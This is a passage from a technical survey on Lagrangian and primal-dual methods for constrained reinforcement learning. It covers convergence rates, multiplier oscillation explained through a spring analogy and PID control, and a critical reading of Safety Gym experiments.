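Many methods regularise the multiplier as well, by adding a quadratic term that pulls it towards zero. This stabilises the multiplier but biases the solution towards violation, because the multiplier can stay positive only if a continuing violation offsets the pull. With τ = 0.1 for both terms, the example settles at λ = 0.941 and x = 0.594, which is 0.094 over the limit. One can shrink τ or tighten the limit in advance to compensate. Ding and colleagues prove that suitable tightening gives a final policy with no violation and only slightly less reward.

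### Guarantees for the last iterate

Regularisation makes it possible to prove convergence for the last iterate, the single policy held when training stops. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the goal as a guarantee that covers several constraints, with a convergence rate that doesn't depend on the number of states and actions.

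Ding and colleagues gave two such results for a single constraint. Their regularised method updates the policy and the multiplier together with the same step size, and its last policy comes within ε of the optimal reward and of the limit after roughly 1/ε⁶ steps. Their optimistic method, which uses no regularisation, takes a provisional step, measures the gradient there, and uses that gradient for the real step. Its error shrinks by a constant factor at each step, but that factor depends on the problem and may be very close to 1. The proof requires that all optimal policies visit the states in the same proportions and that the process may start in any state.

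An experiment on a small problem compared both new methods with an unregularised primal-dual method and a fourth method. The unregularised method's last policy violated the constraint, while both new methods satisfied it. The regularised method earned slightly less reward than the optimistic one, as one would expect from the bias.

Ding and colleagues say their theory extends readily to several constraints. Müller and colleagues disagree, because the step from a small total error to a small violation of each constraint relies on there being only one. They handle several constraints by letting the multipliers range over a wider interval, which grows as ε shrinks. The resulting rate is about 1/ε¹⁰ for problems with a fixed number of steps per episode.

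Lu and colleagues instead focus on finding an accurate multiplier. They then solve the entropy-regularised problem one last time with that multiplier and deploy the resulting policy, so they recover the primal solution directly from the multiplier. If they also solve this problem accurately before every multiplier update, about 1/ε² policy updates suffice in total. With only one policy update per multiplier update, the bound is 1/ε⁵, or 1/ε^3.5 if the first policy starts close enough to the best one for the initial multiplier.

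| Result | Constraints | Updates for an error of ε | Increase when ε falls from 0.1 to 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | One | 1/ε⁶ | 1,000,000 times |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | One | log²(1/ε) | 4 times |
| Müller and colleagues | Several | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10,000,000,000 times |
| Lu and colleagues, accurate inner solution | Several | 1/ε² | 100 times |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per price | Several | 1/ε^3.5 | about 3,200 times |

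The table omits constants and, for the powers of ε, logarithmic factors. All five results assume Slater's condition and, in their basic form, exact knowledge of each policy's expected rewards and costs. They are upper bounds, so the methods may do much better in practice. Lu and colleagues list the regularised method of Ding and colleagues as requiring that every state have some chance of being the starting state, but Ding and colleagues say it doesn't. Lu and colleagues' own results don't require this.

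These rates describe the policy at the end of training, but a method can violate the constraints many times before it converges to a feasible policy. Müller and colleagues also bound the violations during training, for an agent that has to learn an unknown problem as it acts. Their method's strong regret over K episodes grows no faster than K^0.93, apart from logarithmic factors. The share of episodes that violate a constraint by more than any fixed amount therefore tends to zero. But the bound on the average violation per episode falls so slowly that halving it takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. They also explain that no method can guarantee safety in every episode without further assumptions, because the agent can't know that an action is unsafe before anyone has tried it.

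In the simulation, with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the regularised method settled down while the unregularised one kept violating the limit. The regularised runs used settings chosen by experiment, because the settings from the theorem would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

### What remains unproved for deep networks

The rates in the table apply to tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every action in every state. Storing them all is possible for the monitoring problem but not for a robot with a camera. Ding and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both extend their results to log-linear policies, which score each action by a weighted sum of fixed features and choose higher-scoring actions more often. Müller and colleagues leave such extensions open.

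The log-linear results require the features to predict future rewards very accurately. Ding and colleagues need a mean squared error of order ε⁸, and Lu and colleagues need an absolute error of order ε⁴. In the same units, these are of the same order, so for ε = 0.1 both require an absolute error of order 0.0001. Lu and colleagues present their newer condition as an improvement, but it is stricter in one respect, because it must hold for every state and action, while the older one concerns an average.

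A deep network's features change during training. Lu and colleagues list two results for more general policies, one of them by Mondal and Aggarwal, with a rate of 1/ε⁴ for a single constraint. Both results assume Fisher non-degeneracy, which means roughly that every possible change to the weights changes the policy's behaviour at a rate bounded away from zero. Lu and colleagues note that even log-linear policies fail this condition. Many deep networks fail it too. For example, in a network of rectified linear units, a common design, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged.

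For such a network, none of these theorems shows that the last checkpoint of a primal-dual run is close to feasible. Lu and colleagues tested their method only on small tabular problems and left general function approximation and large control tasks to future work.

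## Why multipliers oscillate during training

During training, a primal-dual method often violates the constraint, overcorrects and violates it again before it settles, even on a problem with no duality gap and a unique solution. This happens because the price responds to the violation with a delay. The machine with a speed limit of 1 is simple enough to show this exactly.

### One cycle of violation and correction

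Earlier examples solved for x exactly at each price. A primal-dual method takes one small step on each instead. With step size η for x and a learning rate α for the price, the update is

new x = x − η × (f′(x) + λg′(x)),

new λ = λ + ηα × g(x), or zero if that comes out negative.

For a network, the derivatives f′ and g′ become gradients.

Suppose training starts with a price of zero. The first steps improve only the objective, and x passes the limit. The price starts to rise, but each step adds only a fraction of the current violation. When the price reaches its correct value, x is still over the limit, so the price keeps rising until x is back at the limit. By then the price is too high and pushes x well below the limit. The price then falls, again too slowly, until x returns to the limit from below. It is now too low to hold x there, and a new violation begins.

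*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) describes the same cycle in neural networks. Training fails to enforce the constraint if the price rises too little, and enforces it beyond the required level if the price rises too far or falls too slowly.

### Spirals on the product xy

The delay does most damage when the objective has no curvature. Without wear (a = 0), the machine's Lagrangian is −rx + λ(x − 1), which equals (x − 1)(λ − r) − r. Apart from a constant, it is the product of two distances from the solution. So take the simplest such case, in which one player chooses x to minimise xy and the other chooses y to maximise it. The solution is x = y = 0, and simultaneous gradient steps give

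new x = x − ηy, new y = y + ηx.

If we square both updates and add them, the cross terms cancel and x² + y² is multiplied by 1 + η² at each step, so the distance from the solution is multiplied by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows by only 0.5% per step, but after 1,000 steps it is 145 times what it was. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that simultaneous updates diverge at every step size in bilinear games like this one.

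If the second player uses the new x instead of the old one, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant. For η below 2, the points therefore stay on an ellipse and circle the solution forever. Their average does converge to the solution, according to *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018).

Alternating updates require no extra computation for a Lagrangian. One measures g(x), updates the price, and then updates x at the new price without evaluating f or g again.

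### The machine as a weight on a spring

With wear, the machine has some friction. Let the steps become very small, and write ẋ for the rate at which x changes over training and ẍ for the rate at which ẋ changes. While the price is positive, the updates become

ẋ = r − ax − λ, λ̇ = α(x − 1).

Differentiating the first equation gives ẍ = −aẋ − λ̇, and substituting the second gives

ẍ + aẋ + α(x − 1) = 0.

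This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The spring pulls x towards the limit with stiffness α, and the curvature of the objective, a, acts as friction. The reward r does not appear in the equation, so it affects the correct multiplier but not the oscillation around it.

Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, derived the general form for networks with many variables. The friction becomes the matrix ∇²f + λ∇²g, the curvature of the Lagrangian. If that matrix is positive definite, so that the Lagrangian curves upwards in every direction, friction removes energy from the motion and a bounded system settles on a solution that satisfies the constraint. *Analog Circuits for Constrained Optimization* reports the same behaviour in physical circuits, where stronger constraint forces made the measured voltages swing around their target before settling.

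Let the machine start at x = 0 with r = 3 and λ = 3, so that the price exactly cancels the reward and the machine is at rest. With α = 1, the first swing takes x past the limit by 16% if a = 1 and by 73% if a = 0.2. The second case goes through the whole cycle:

| Training time | x | Price (correct value 2.8) | What is happening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | Slack, so the price starts to fall |
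| 1.68 | 1, rising | 1.95 | The price is lowest as x reaches the limit |
| 3.16 | 1.73 | 2.65 | Largest violation |
| 4.84 | 1, falling | 3.42 | The price is highest as x returns to the limit |
| 6.31 | 0.47 | 2.91 | Most slack |
| 7.99 | 1, rising | 2.35 | A second violation begins |

Each swing is 73% as large as the one before. Starting with the correct price does not prevent the overshoot. For a = 1 the correct price is 2, but if x starts at 0 with that price, the slack lowers the price to 1.45 before x reaches the limit, and x then exceeds the limit by 30%. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that even if the initial price happens to be optimal, it may drift, because each iteration only partly optimises the policy.

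Updates take steps of finite size, which can cancel the damping. While the system oscillates, simultaneous updates multiply the size of the swings by √(1 − aη + αη²) at each step, and alternating updates multiply it by √(1 − aη). With a = 0.2, α = 1 and η = 0.3, the swings grow by 1.5% per step under simultaneous updates and shrink by 3% under alternating ones.

### Flat objectives, fast prices and slow prices

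For a machine that starts at rest below the limit, the overshoot depends on a single number, the damping ratio ζ = a/(2√α). As a share of the starting distance from the limit, it is

exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)),

and it disappears once ζ reaches 1.

| | α = 0.25 | α = 1 | α = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a = 1 | none | 16% | 44% |
| a = 0.2 | 53% | 73% | 85% |

An objective with little curvature makes the violation worse because only curvature resists the movement of x. If x is moving quickly towards the limit, little then slows it down except the price, which is still falling. A price that adjusts quickly makes this worse because it falls further during the approach. Platt and Barr met the extreme case when they used a network to decode noisy signals. Their objective was linear, so it had no curvature, and the oscillations of their basic method did not die down.

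Lowering α seems the obvious cure. With a = 0.2, an α of 0.01 or less removes the overshoot. But training usually starts with a price of zero, and a slow price then allows a long early violation. Take a = 1 and r = 3, and start at the limit with no price:

| α | Highest x | Time until x first returns to the limit | Violation added up over that time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 2.93 | never, approaches from above | 200 |
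| 1 | 2.09 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.71 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The last column follows from the rule that the total violation equals the rise in the multiplier divided by its learning rate. At α = 0.01, x takes about 300 units of time to come within 0.1 of the limit. So a higher learning rate for the multiplier makes violations worse when x starts well within the limit, and milder when the multiplier starts too low.

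This helps to explain why Stooke and colleagues found that faster price updates reduced the cost oscillations in simulated robots rather than enlarging them. The agents earned less reward, however, because the price swung between its extremes and interrupted their learning.

Many convergence proofs require a price that changes much more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may violate the constraint before such a price takes full effect, and Ding and colleagues add that methods with two different speeds are hard to tune. The right speed also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling the rewards doubles the correct price, and so doubles the total violation needed to reach it at a given learning rate. Stooke and colleagues compensate by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so that a given price has roughly the same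 influence whatever the scale of the rewards.

### The price as an integral controller

Engineers have long dealt with similar delays in integral controllers, such as a cruise control that adjusts the throttle in proportion to the accumulated speed error. Stooke and colleagues classify the usual multiplier update as integral control because, apart from the clipping at zero, it sets the price to α times the accumulated violation.

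The price changes fastest when the violation is largest and stops changing when x is at the limit, so it peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the violation does. In the table of the full cycle, the violation peaks at time 3.16 and the price at time 4.84, in a cycle of length 6.31. Stooke and colleagues found the same quarter-cycle lag between cost and price when they trained a simulated four-legged robot.

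They propose adding a term proportional to the current violation, so that the price responds at once. Its rate of change becomes

λ̇ = αg + βġ,

where ġ is the rate at which the violation changes. In the machine, ġ = ẋ, and the same substitution as before gives

ẍ + (a + β)ẋ + α(x − 1) = 0.

The coefficient β adds to the friction. With a = 0.2 and β = 1, the overshoot falls from 73% to about 9.5%, and with β = 1.8 it disappears. The integral term is still needed because holding x at the limit requires a positive multiplier even when the current violation is zero.

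Too much friction is also a problem, because x then approaches the limit slowly. With β = 10, it closes only about a tenth of the remaining distance per unit of time. If it approaches from above, it violates the constraint the whole way. Sohrabi and colleagues observed this when they limited how many connections an image classifier could keep. Raising the proportional coefficient at first stopped the network from becoming sparser than necessary, but raising it too far left the network over its limit when training ended.

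A derivative term makes the price respond to how fast the violation is changing. It can raise the price while x is still below the limit, before any violation occurs. For the machine, a derivative coefficient γ gives

(1 + γ)ẍ + (a + β)ẋ + α(x − 1) = 0,

so the term acts like extra weight on the spring. A heavier object is harder to accelerate, which helps if the price starts too low. With a = 1, α = 1, no proportional term and the start at the limit with a price of zero, setting γ = 1 reduces the highest speed from 2.09 to 1.90. But a heavier object is also harder to stop. In the case with a = 0.2 and β = 1, the same γ raises the overshoot from 9.5% to 23%.

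Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that derivative control may be prone to instability. Their derivative term responds only to rising costs, so it never opposes a decrease. They also smooth the proportional and derivative signals, since the difference between two noisy measurements may be mostly noise.

### Three methods with the same damping

In the augmented Lagrangian, the gradient of λg + ½ρg² is (λ + ρg)∇g, so the step on x uses an effective price of λ + ρg, where λ is accumulated from past violations and ρg is proportional to the current one. In the machine, this adds ρ to the friction, exactly as β did.

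An optimistic update reaches the same price by another route. It adds to each price step a multiple of the latest change in the violation:

new λ = λ + ηα × g(now) + ω × (g(now) − g(before)).

Over a whole run, the differences add up to the last measurement minus the first, so the total is the accumulated violation plus ω times the current violation, up to a constant. When the violation is shrinking, the difference term is negative and slows the rise in the price before it overshoots.

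In *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove that, for equality constraints, the two methods produce exactly the same sequence of x if ω = ρ and the starting prices match. This holds with Adam and similar optimisers as well as with plain gradient steps. For inequality constraints, the methods clip the price at different points and may take different paths, but the paper also proves that they converge locally to the same solutions under standard regularity conditions.

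The squared charge and proportional control both add a term of the form ρg∇²g to the friction matrix, and this term can be negative. Stooke and colleagues claimed an advantage for proportional control on this point, and their formula appears to lack the term. But the price λ in their formula already contains βg, so λ∇²g includes the same term, with β in place of ρ.

The shared mechanism matters most for nonconvex problems, where friction can be negative. In the cosine problem, where the Lagrangian is concave, plain updates push x away from the constrained solution even at the correct local price. A squared term with a large enough coefficient reverses the curvature there, and so does a proportional term with the same coefficient. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that the local guarantee for the augmented Lagrangian carries over to optimistic updates in this way. Platt and Barr found that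 any coefficient from 0.02 to 2 damped the oscillation in their noisy-signal decoder.

Too large a coefficient, however, makes the problem badly conditioned. With a = 0.2, α = 1 and a coefficient of 10, the fastest part of the motion is about 100 times as fast as the slowest. The step size must be small enough for the fast part, so the slow part takes many steps.

The equivalence also requires exactly one gradient step on x per multiplier update. With several steps, only the first uses a fresh measurement of the violation. The later ones minimise the ordinary Lagrangian with the multiplier fixed, which may push x away from a solution of a nonconvex problem. Optimisers that use second derivatives also break the equivalence, because the ordinary Lagrangian lacks the curvature of the squared term. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in both cases.

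### Noise, momentum and resets

Sohrabi and colleagues apply the proportional term to a moving average of the violation instead of its latest value, and call the method νPI. At ν = 0 there is no averaging and the method is an ordinary proportional-integral controller. Suppose the accumulated part has a coefficient of 0.1, the proportional part 0.4, and the previous violation was 1:

| Current violation | Price change, integral only | Price change, with the proportional part |
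| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | +0.12 | +0.20 |
| 0.9 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.15 |

In the last row, the multiplier falls although the constraint is still violated. This is the right response only if the improvement is real and not sampling noise. In an experiment on fair classification, νPI without averaging amplified the measurement noise and became unstable. Setting ν = 0.99, which averages over about 100 updates, fixed this but also makes νPI slower to respond to real changes.

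The same analysis explains why momentum, which speeds up the training of network weights, is harmful when applied to multipliers. Momentum carries part of each step into the next. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that ordinary positive momentum is a νPI controller with a negative proportional coefficient, so it reduces damping. It raises the multiplier more strongly while the violation is shrinking and less strongly while it is growing. Negative momentum makes this coefficient positive and can damp the oscillation.

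Another remedy, the dual restart, sets the price to zero as soon as x is strictly inside the limit. This prevents excess caution but discards a price that may still be needed. With a = 1, r = 3 and α = 1, the machine's speed climbs to 2.09, returns to the limit after 3.6 units of time, and climbs again because the price has been reset to zero. This cycle repeats forever, and the speed is above the limit essentially all the time. Sohrabi and colleagues warn that sampling noise can also trigger a restart by making a binding constraint look slack.

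### A planned path to the limit

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). They treat every influence on the cost other than the multiplier (the incentive to increase reward, sampling noise, changes in the policy) as one disturbance. A running calculation, called an observer, estimates this disturbance from the measured cost and the multiplier so that the multiplier can cancel it.

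They also replace the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly down to the limit. For example, if the cost starts at 100 with no trend and the limit is 25, the target is

25 + 75(1 + ct)e^(−ct),

where t is training time and c sets the speed. The target is still about 80 at t = 1/c and about 28 at t = 5/c. Asking for less correction at the start avoids a sudden jump in the price and the overshoot that follows, but the plan itself permits violations during this period.

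The theorem shows that a sufficiently responsive observer has a smaller estimation error at every frequency than integral control, which is the usual update. With a further condition on its speed, the observer also has less lag. The theorem does not compare it with a well-tuned controller that has proportional, integral and derivative terms. Substituting the observer into the price leaves only those three terms, plus a correction for the moving target. (The printed model adds the price to the acceleration of the cost, but the update makes sense only if the price is subtracted.) The method's contribution is therefore the planned path and a rule for choosing the three coefficients together. The rule depends on bounds for how strongly the disturbance responds to the cost and how fast it varies, which are hard to know for a neural network.

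### A separate price for every state

A single multiplier is enough for a single limit on total cost. When a constraint must hold in every state, as when a car must never leave its lane, each state needs its own multiplier. Since there may be infinitely many states, a second neural network usually computes the multiplier from the state.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* why a network that assigns a multiplier to each state oscillates more than a single multiplier. The network generalises, so an excessive multiplier in a dangerous state also raises the multipliers of nearby safe states and makes the policy too cautious there. Once the policy avoids a danger, the training data contain fewer examples of it, and the network may stop assigning the high multiplier that kept the policy away.

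The usual gradient step on the network's weights also distorts the price change. Suppose the price is e^w for a single weight w. The gradient step changes w in proportion to the violation times e^w, which changes the price in proportion to the violation times e^(2w). The same small violation therefore moves a price of 10 about 100 times as far as a price of 1. Zhang, Yang and colleagues avoid this by first calculating what the new price should be in each state,

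target λ = λ + ρ × violation, or zero if that comes out negative,

and then training the network to reproduce these targets, as in ordinary regression. They also add the squared charge to the policy's objective, so that the policy responds to a violation before the price network has caught up.

They prove that the prices converge and that any limit point of the policies is feasible and optimal, under assumptions that include solving for the policy in each round. One constraint function they offer is the discounted number of future violations, which must be at most zero. Because that number is never negative, Slater's condition fails and the target price never falls, however safe the policy becomes. Only errors in the regression can lower a price that is too high in a safe state.

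### Convergence puts no cap on violations

With the plain update, the machine converges to a speed of exactly 1 for every positive a. A theorem that states only this applies equally to the run that exceeds the limit by 73% and the run that exceeds it by 16%. The overshoot also grows in proportion to the starting distance. If the limit were 10 instead of 1, and r and the starting price were high enough to keep the price positive, the machine with a = 0.2 would exceed the limit by 7.3 on the first swing.

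Ding and colleagues object to asymptotic guarantees in general because a method can converge in the limit and still overshoot during any finite period. Sohrabi and colleagues also say Lagrangian methods do not keep every iterate feasible, and they judge these methods by the constraint violation in the limit or at the end of a fixed training budget.

A separate argument bounds the violation. Platt and Barr's energy for the machine, ½ẋ² + ½α(x − 1)², never rises, because friction drains it. A machine that starts at rest, 1 away from the limit, can never exceed the limit by more than 1, however flat the objective. If it starts at the limit with a price that is too low by 2, the excess is at most 2/√α. A designer who knew the overshoot could also set the target below the limit. With a = 0.2, a target of 0.57 would keep the first swing just under 1, but the machine would then settle at 0.57 unless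 somebody raised the target later.

In a neural network, the friction matrix changes throughout training and may not be positive definite. When it isn't, the energy can grow and the cap no longer holds.

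## Experiments in simulated control tasks

No theorem bounds a neural network's constraint violations during training, so researchers measure them, mostly on simulated robots. The best-known tests come from Safety Gym, a set of tasks that Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei introduced in 2019.

### The tasks and the measures

In a typical task, as Stooke and colleagues describe it, a robot moves around an open floor. It earns a small reward for moving towards a goal and a large one for reaching it, after which a new goal appears at random. The episode ends after 1,000 steps. Hazards lie in new places each episode, often on the way to the goal. Touching one incurs a cost but need not slow the robot down, so the quickest route often has the highest cost. The robots range from Point, little more than a moving dot, to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. Each task is a constrained Markov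 decision process with a limit, such as 25, on the average cost per episode.

Papers measure violations in different ways. Many report the average cost at the end of training, which shows whether the final policy is feasible. Stooke and colleagues also add up the amounts by which the policy's average cost exceeded the limit at each training update, so slack at one update can't offset a violation at another. Both measures average over episodes, so they don't show differences between episodes. Other papers report the share of episodes over the limit, or upper quantiles of the cost. For example, a 99% quantile of 60 means that 99% of episodes had a cost of 60 or less.

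Suppose the limit is 25. One agent incurs a cost of 24 in every episode, while another incurs no cost in four episodes out of five and 100 in the fifth. Both agents are formally feasible and stay within the limit by the first two measures, and the second has the lower average cost, 20. But the second agent exceeds 25 in a fifth of its episodes, and its 90% quantile is 100.

### Early results in Safety Gym

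The main alternative to pricing at the time was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and others proposed in 2017. CPO restricts each policy update so that the new policy should still roughly satisfy the constraint, which requires a time-consuming search at every step. According to Stooke and colleagues, simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in the 2019 tests, although only CPO guaranteed near-feasibility at every update.

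The Lagrangian methods still violated their limits during training. Stooke and colleagues saw costs oscillate, or overshoot and settle slowly, in most Safety Gym tasks. They added the proportional term described in the last section and compared total violations on four tasks, with four runs per setting. The tasks used the Point robot, a wheeled Car and Doggo. The cost limit was 25 for Point and between 50 and 200 for Doggo.

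The proportional term reduced the total violation on all four tasks when the price's learning rate was below 0.1. Above that, the fast integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. On a Doggo task with a limit of 50, the proportional term also produced combinations of high reward and low total violation that the plain update didn't reach at any learning rate. On another Doggo task, a derivative term prevented overshoot. Agents trained without a constraint exceeded the limits, so the limits restricted behaviour. These results show that much of the violation during training came from the update rule rather than from the task.

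### Sweeping a fixed multiplier

Judging a learned multiplier also requires knowing what fixed multipliers can achieve. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a later suite of the same kind. In four tasks, the Point robot has to circle, reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. In the other four, a runner (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah or Ant) has to move as fast as possible within a speed limit.

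Spoor and colleagues did ten runs of 35 million steps for every setting, or 2,480 runs in total. For each multiplier, they plotted the average return, or total reward per episode, against the average cost over the last 5% of training. The curve is an empirical frontier, an estimate of the best return available at each level of cost.

The frontiers have different shapes. On the Circle task, tightening the limit below about 20 reduces return a lot, while loosening it above 20 adds little. On the Button task, the frontier is nearly straight. A limit of 25 can therefore be severe in one task and almost irrelevant in another, and Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every method at several limits.

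At a limit of 25, the best multiplier also varied widely, from 0.73 on Push to 4.33 on Button. On Hopper, it fell from 1.11 to 0.07 when the limit rose from 25 to 400. This agrees with the earlier argument that the right multiplier is specific to one problem and one limit. On Goal, raising the multiplier from 2.31 to 4.67 reduced the average cost from 25.5 to 8.5, but also the return from 23.8 to 5.8.

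These multipliers aren't quite prices, because Spoor and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient, as Stooke and colleagues had proposed, so that a multiplier of 1 gives reward and cost equal influence. The effective price is the multiplier times a ratio that changes during training. With exact gradients, reward and cost could balance only at a multiplier of 1, because two opposing gradients of equal length cancel only if they have equal weights. Noise in the measured gradients presumably explains why other multipliers also gave intermediate costs. The sweep therefore shows how sensitive training is to a relative weight, but it doesn't trace the dual function.

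### Fixed and learned multipliers under strict and loose limits

Spoor and colleagues then compared the best fixed multiplier with multipliers learned by the plain update and by a PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controller with its derivative term switched off. Each task had a strict and a loose limit. The table shows which method had the highest return among those whose average cost over ten runs stayed within the limit.

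| Task | Limits | Best fixed multiplier | Best method, strict limit | Best method, loose limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle | 10, 25 | 1.07, 0.80 | Fixed | PID |
| Goal | 10, 25 | 4.67, 2.31 | Plain update | None feasible |
| Button | 10, 25 | 7.95, 4.33 | Plain update | PID |
| Push | 10, 25 | 2.24, 0.73 | Plain update | PID |
| Hopper | 25, 400 | 1.11, 0.07 | Plain update | PID |
| Walker2d | 25, 400 | 1.19, 0.53 | Plain update | Plain update |
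| HalfCheetah | 25, 400 | 1.70, 0.79 | PID | Fixed |
| Ant | 25, 400 | 1.28, 0.61 | PID | Plain update |

Under strict limits, the plain update met the limit on seven of the eight tasks, the fixed multiplier on six and PID on three. Under loose limits, the plain update met it on five, the fixed multiplier on three and PID on six. Some of the failures were tiny. On Goal with a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier and the plain update both averaged about 25.5. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is consistently best and that the ranking depends on how strict the limit is.

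A simpler explanation for the poor PID results under strict limits may be that the coefficients were too small. Spoor and colleagues set both to 0.0001, which they describe as the most common practical choice, while Stooke and colleagues had used proportional coefficients of 0.25 and 1. At 0.0001, a violation of 100 adds only 0.01 to the multiplier through the proportional term, which provides almost no damping. The integral term also raises the multiplier slowly. On Goal with a limit of 10, the multiplier starts at 1 and should reach about 4.67. By the earlier rule for total violation, this takes violations that sum to 36,700. With one update per 20,000 steps, a run has 1,750 updates, so the cost would have to exceed the limit by an average of 21 throughout training. The cost was still 17 over the limit at the end, which suggests that the multiplier was still rising when training stopped.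 Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one PID configuration.

Learning the multiplier made the final cost more consistent across runs under the loose speed limits. With a limit of 400 on HalfCheetah, the standard deviation of the final cost across runs was 428 with a fixed multiplier, 191 with the plain update and 62 with PID. Both learned multipliers also gave a smaller spread than the fixed one on the other three speed tasks. Unlike a fixed multiplier, a learned one can adjust when a run's cost is unusually high.

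Individual runs can exceed the limit even when the average cost is within it. With the plain update on Ant, the average cost was 323 against a limit of 400, but the standard deviation was 163. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need.

### Telling a duality gap from bad training

None of these experiments measures a duality gap, because that would require the global optimum of both the constrained and the priced problem, and training may fall short of both. Suppose both optimal values are 100, but the best constrained run earns 90 and the best priced run reaches a Lagrangian value of 97. There would appear to be a gap of 7 when there is none. Training shortfalls could also hide a real gap.

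The Hopper frontier, for example, is steep up to a cost of about 25, fairly flat up to about 300, and then steep again. The zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues implies that, over all policies, the best return is a concave function of the limit, so the slope of the frontier should never rise. The second steep part might mean that the network can't represent the intermediate policies, which would be a real gap for that network, or that training failed to find them. On the same task, a higher multiplier also gave a higher return over a small range, which Spoor and colleagues suggest may be due to smoothing across widely varying runs.

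The HalfCheetah runs with a fixed multiplier are just as ambiguous. Their average cost was 284, with a standard deviation of 428, in a task where costs range from zero to about 1,000. This spread means some runs ended far above the average while most stayed below it. In the cosine problem, the minimiser jumped between two extremes because of a duality gap, but the same jump occurred when minimising −x, a problem with no gap. Different runs might also have got stuck in different places.

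In one case, the data do suggest bad training. On Ant with a limit of 25, the fixed-multiplier runs averaged a return of −2,602 at a cost of 0.5, while PID averaged 3,332 at a cost of 18.6. The PID result has the better Lagrangian value unless the price exceeds about 328 units of return per unit of cost. A price that high is hard to believe, because moving from the PID result to the fixed-multiplier result under the loose limit (a return of 4,023 at a cost of 506) gains only about 1.4 units of return per unit of cost. The fixed-multiplier returns at the limit of 25 had a standard deviation of 6,697, which suggests that a few of those runs collapsed.

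The frontier depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task. Most of the experiments used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. In a preliminary test on Circle, with five runs per multiplier, Spoor and colleagues replaced PPO with soft actor-critic and got a different, generally worse frontier.

### Violations while the price adjusts

The largest recently reported gains in constraint satisfaction during training come from the disturbance-rejecting controller described in the last section. Zhang and colleagues report that it reduces the share of episodes over the limit by up to 74%, the size of violations by up to 89% and the average cost by up to 67%. They compared it with the plain update and a PID controller, using a limit of 25 and five random seeds in the main tests. The table gives the average share of training episodes over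 the limit for the two wheeled robots, with PPO as the learning algorithm.

| Robot and task | Plain update | PID | Disturbance-rejecting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car, Goal | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Car, Button | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| Car, Push | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| Car, Circle | 47% | 53% | 21% |
| Racecar, Goal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| Racecar, Button | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Racecar, Push | 58% | 71% | 47% |
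| Racecar, Circle | 58% | 57% | 40% |

The new controller did better than PID on all eight tasks. The reductions ranged from 17% to 60% and averaged 36%, about half the headline figure. The size of violations fell by 42% on average, with no improvement on Racecar Circle. Results varied a lot between seeds, so the difference on any one task is uncertain, but eight results in the same direction are unlikely to be chance. With the new controller, between a fifth and four fifths of training episodes still broke the limit. A third robot, Ant, rarely broke it with any controller on three of its four tasks, so those three tasks are a weak test of the method.

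The figures of 74%, 89% and 67% match a single comparison on Racecar Goal, between the new controller at the best of three values of one coefficient and a PID controller at one setting. Another of the paper's tables assigns the same results to the Car Push task and a different learning algorithm. There, the PID controller broke the limit in 38% of episodes instead of 79%, which would make the reduction 47% rather than 74%. The coefficient also matters. At its highest value on Car Push with PPO, the new controller broke the limit in 86% of episodes, compared with 67% for PID and 46% for the plain update.

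The 89% figure also combines a drop in how often episodes break the limit with a drop in how far they exceed it. Zhang and colleagues define the size of violations as the average excess among episodes that break the limit, but their numbers fit an average over all episodes. In the headline comparison, PID broke the limit of 25 in 79.25% of episodes, with a violation size of 23.88 and an average cost of 46.44. If the excess of 23.88 applied only to the violating episodes, the average cost could be at most 25 + 0.7925 × 23.88, or 43.9, which is below the reported value. Dividing each violation size by the share of violating episodes gives an average excess in those episodes of 30.1 for PID and 12.2 for the new controller, a reduction of 59%.

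Which controller is better can depend on the measure. On Car Circle with DDPG, a learning algorithm that reuses old experience, the new controller broke the limit more often than PID (51.5% of episodes versus 39.8%), but its violation size was smaller (7.7 versus 13.6).

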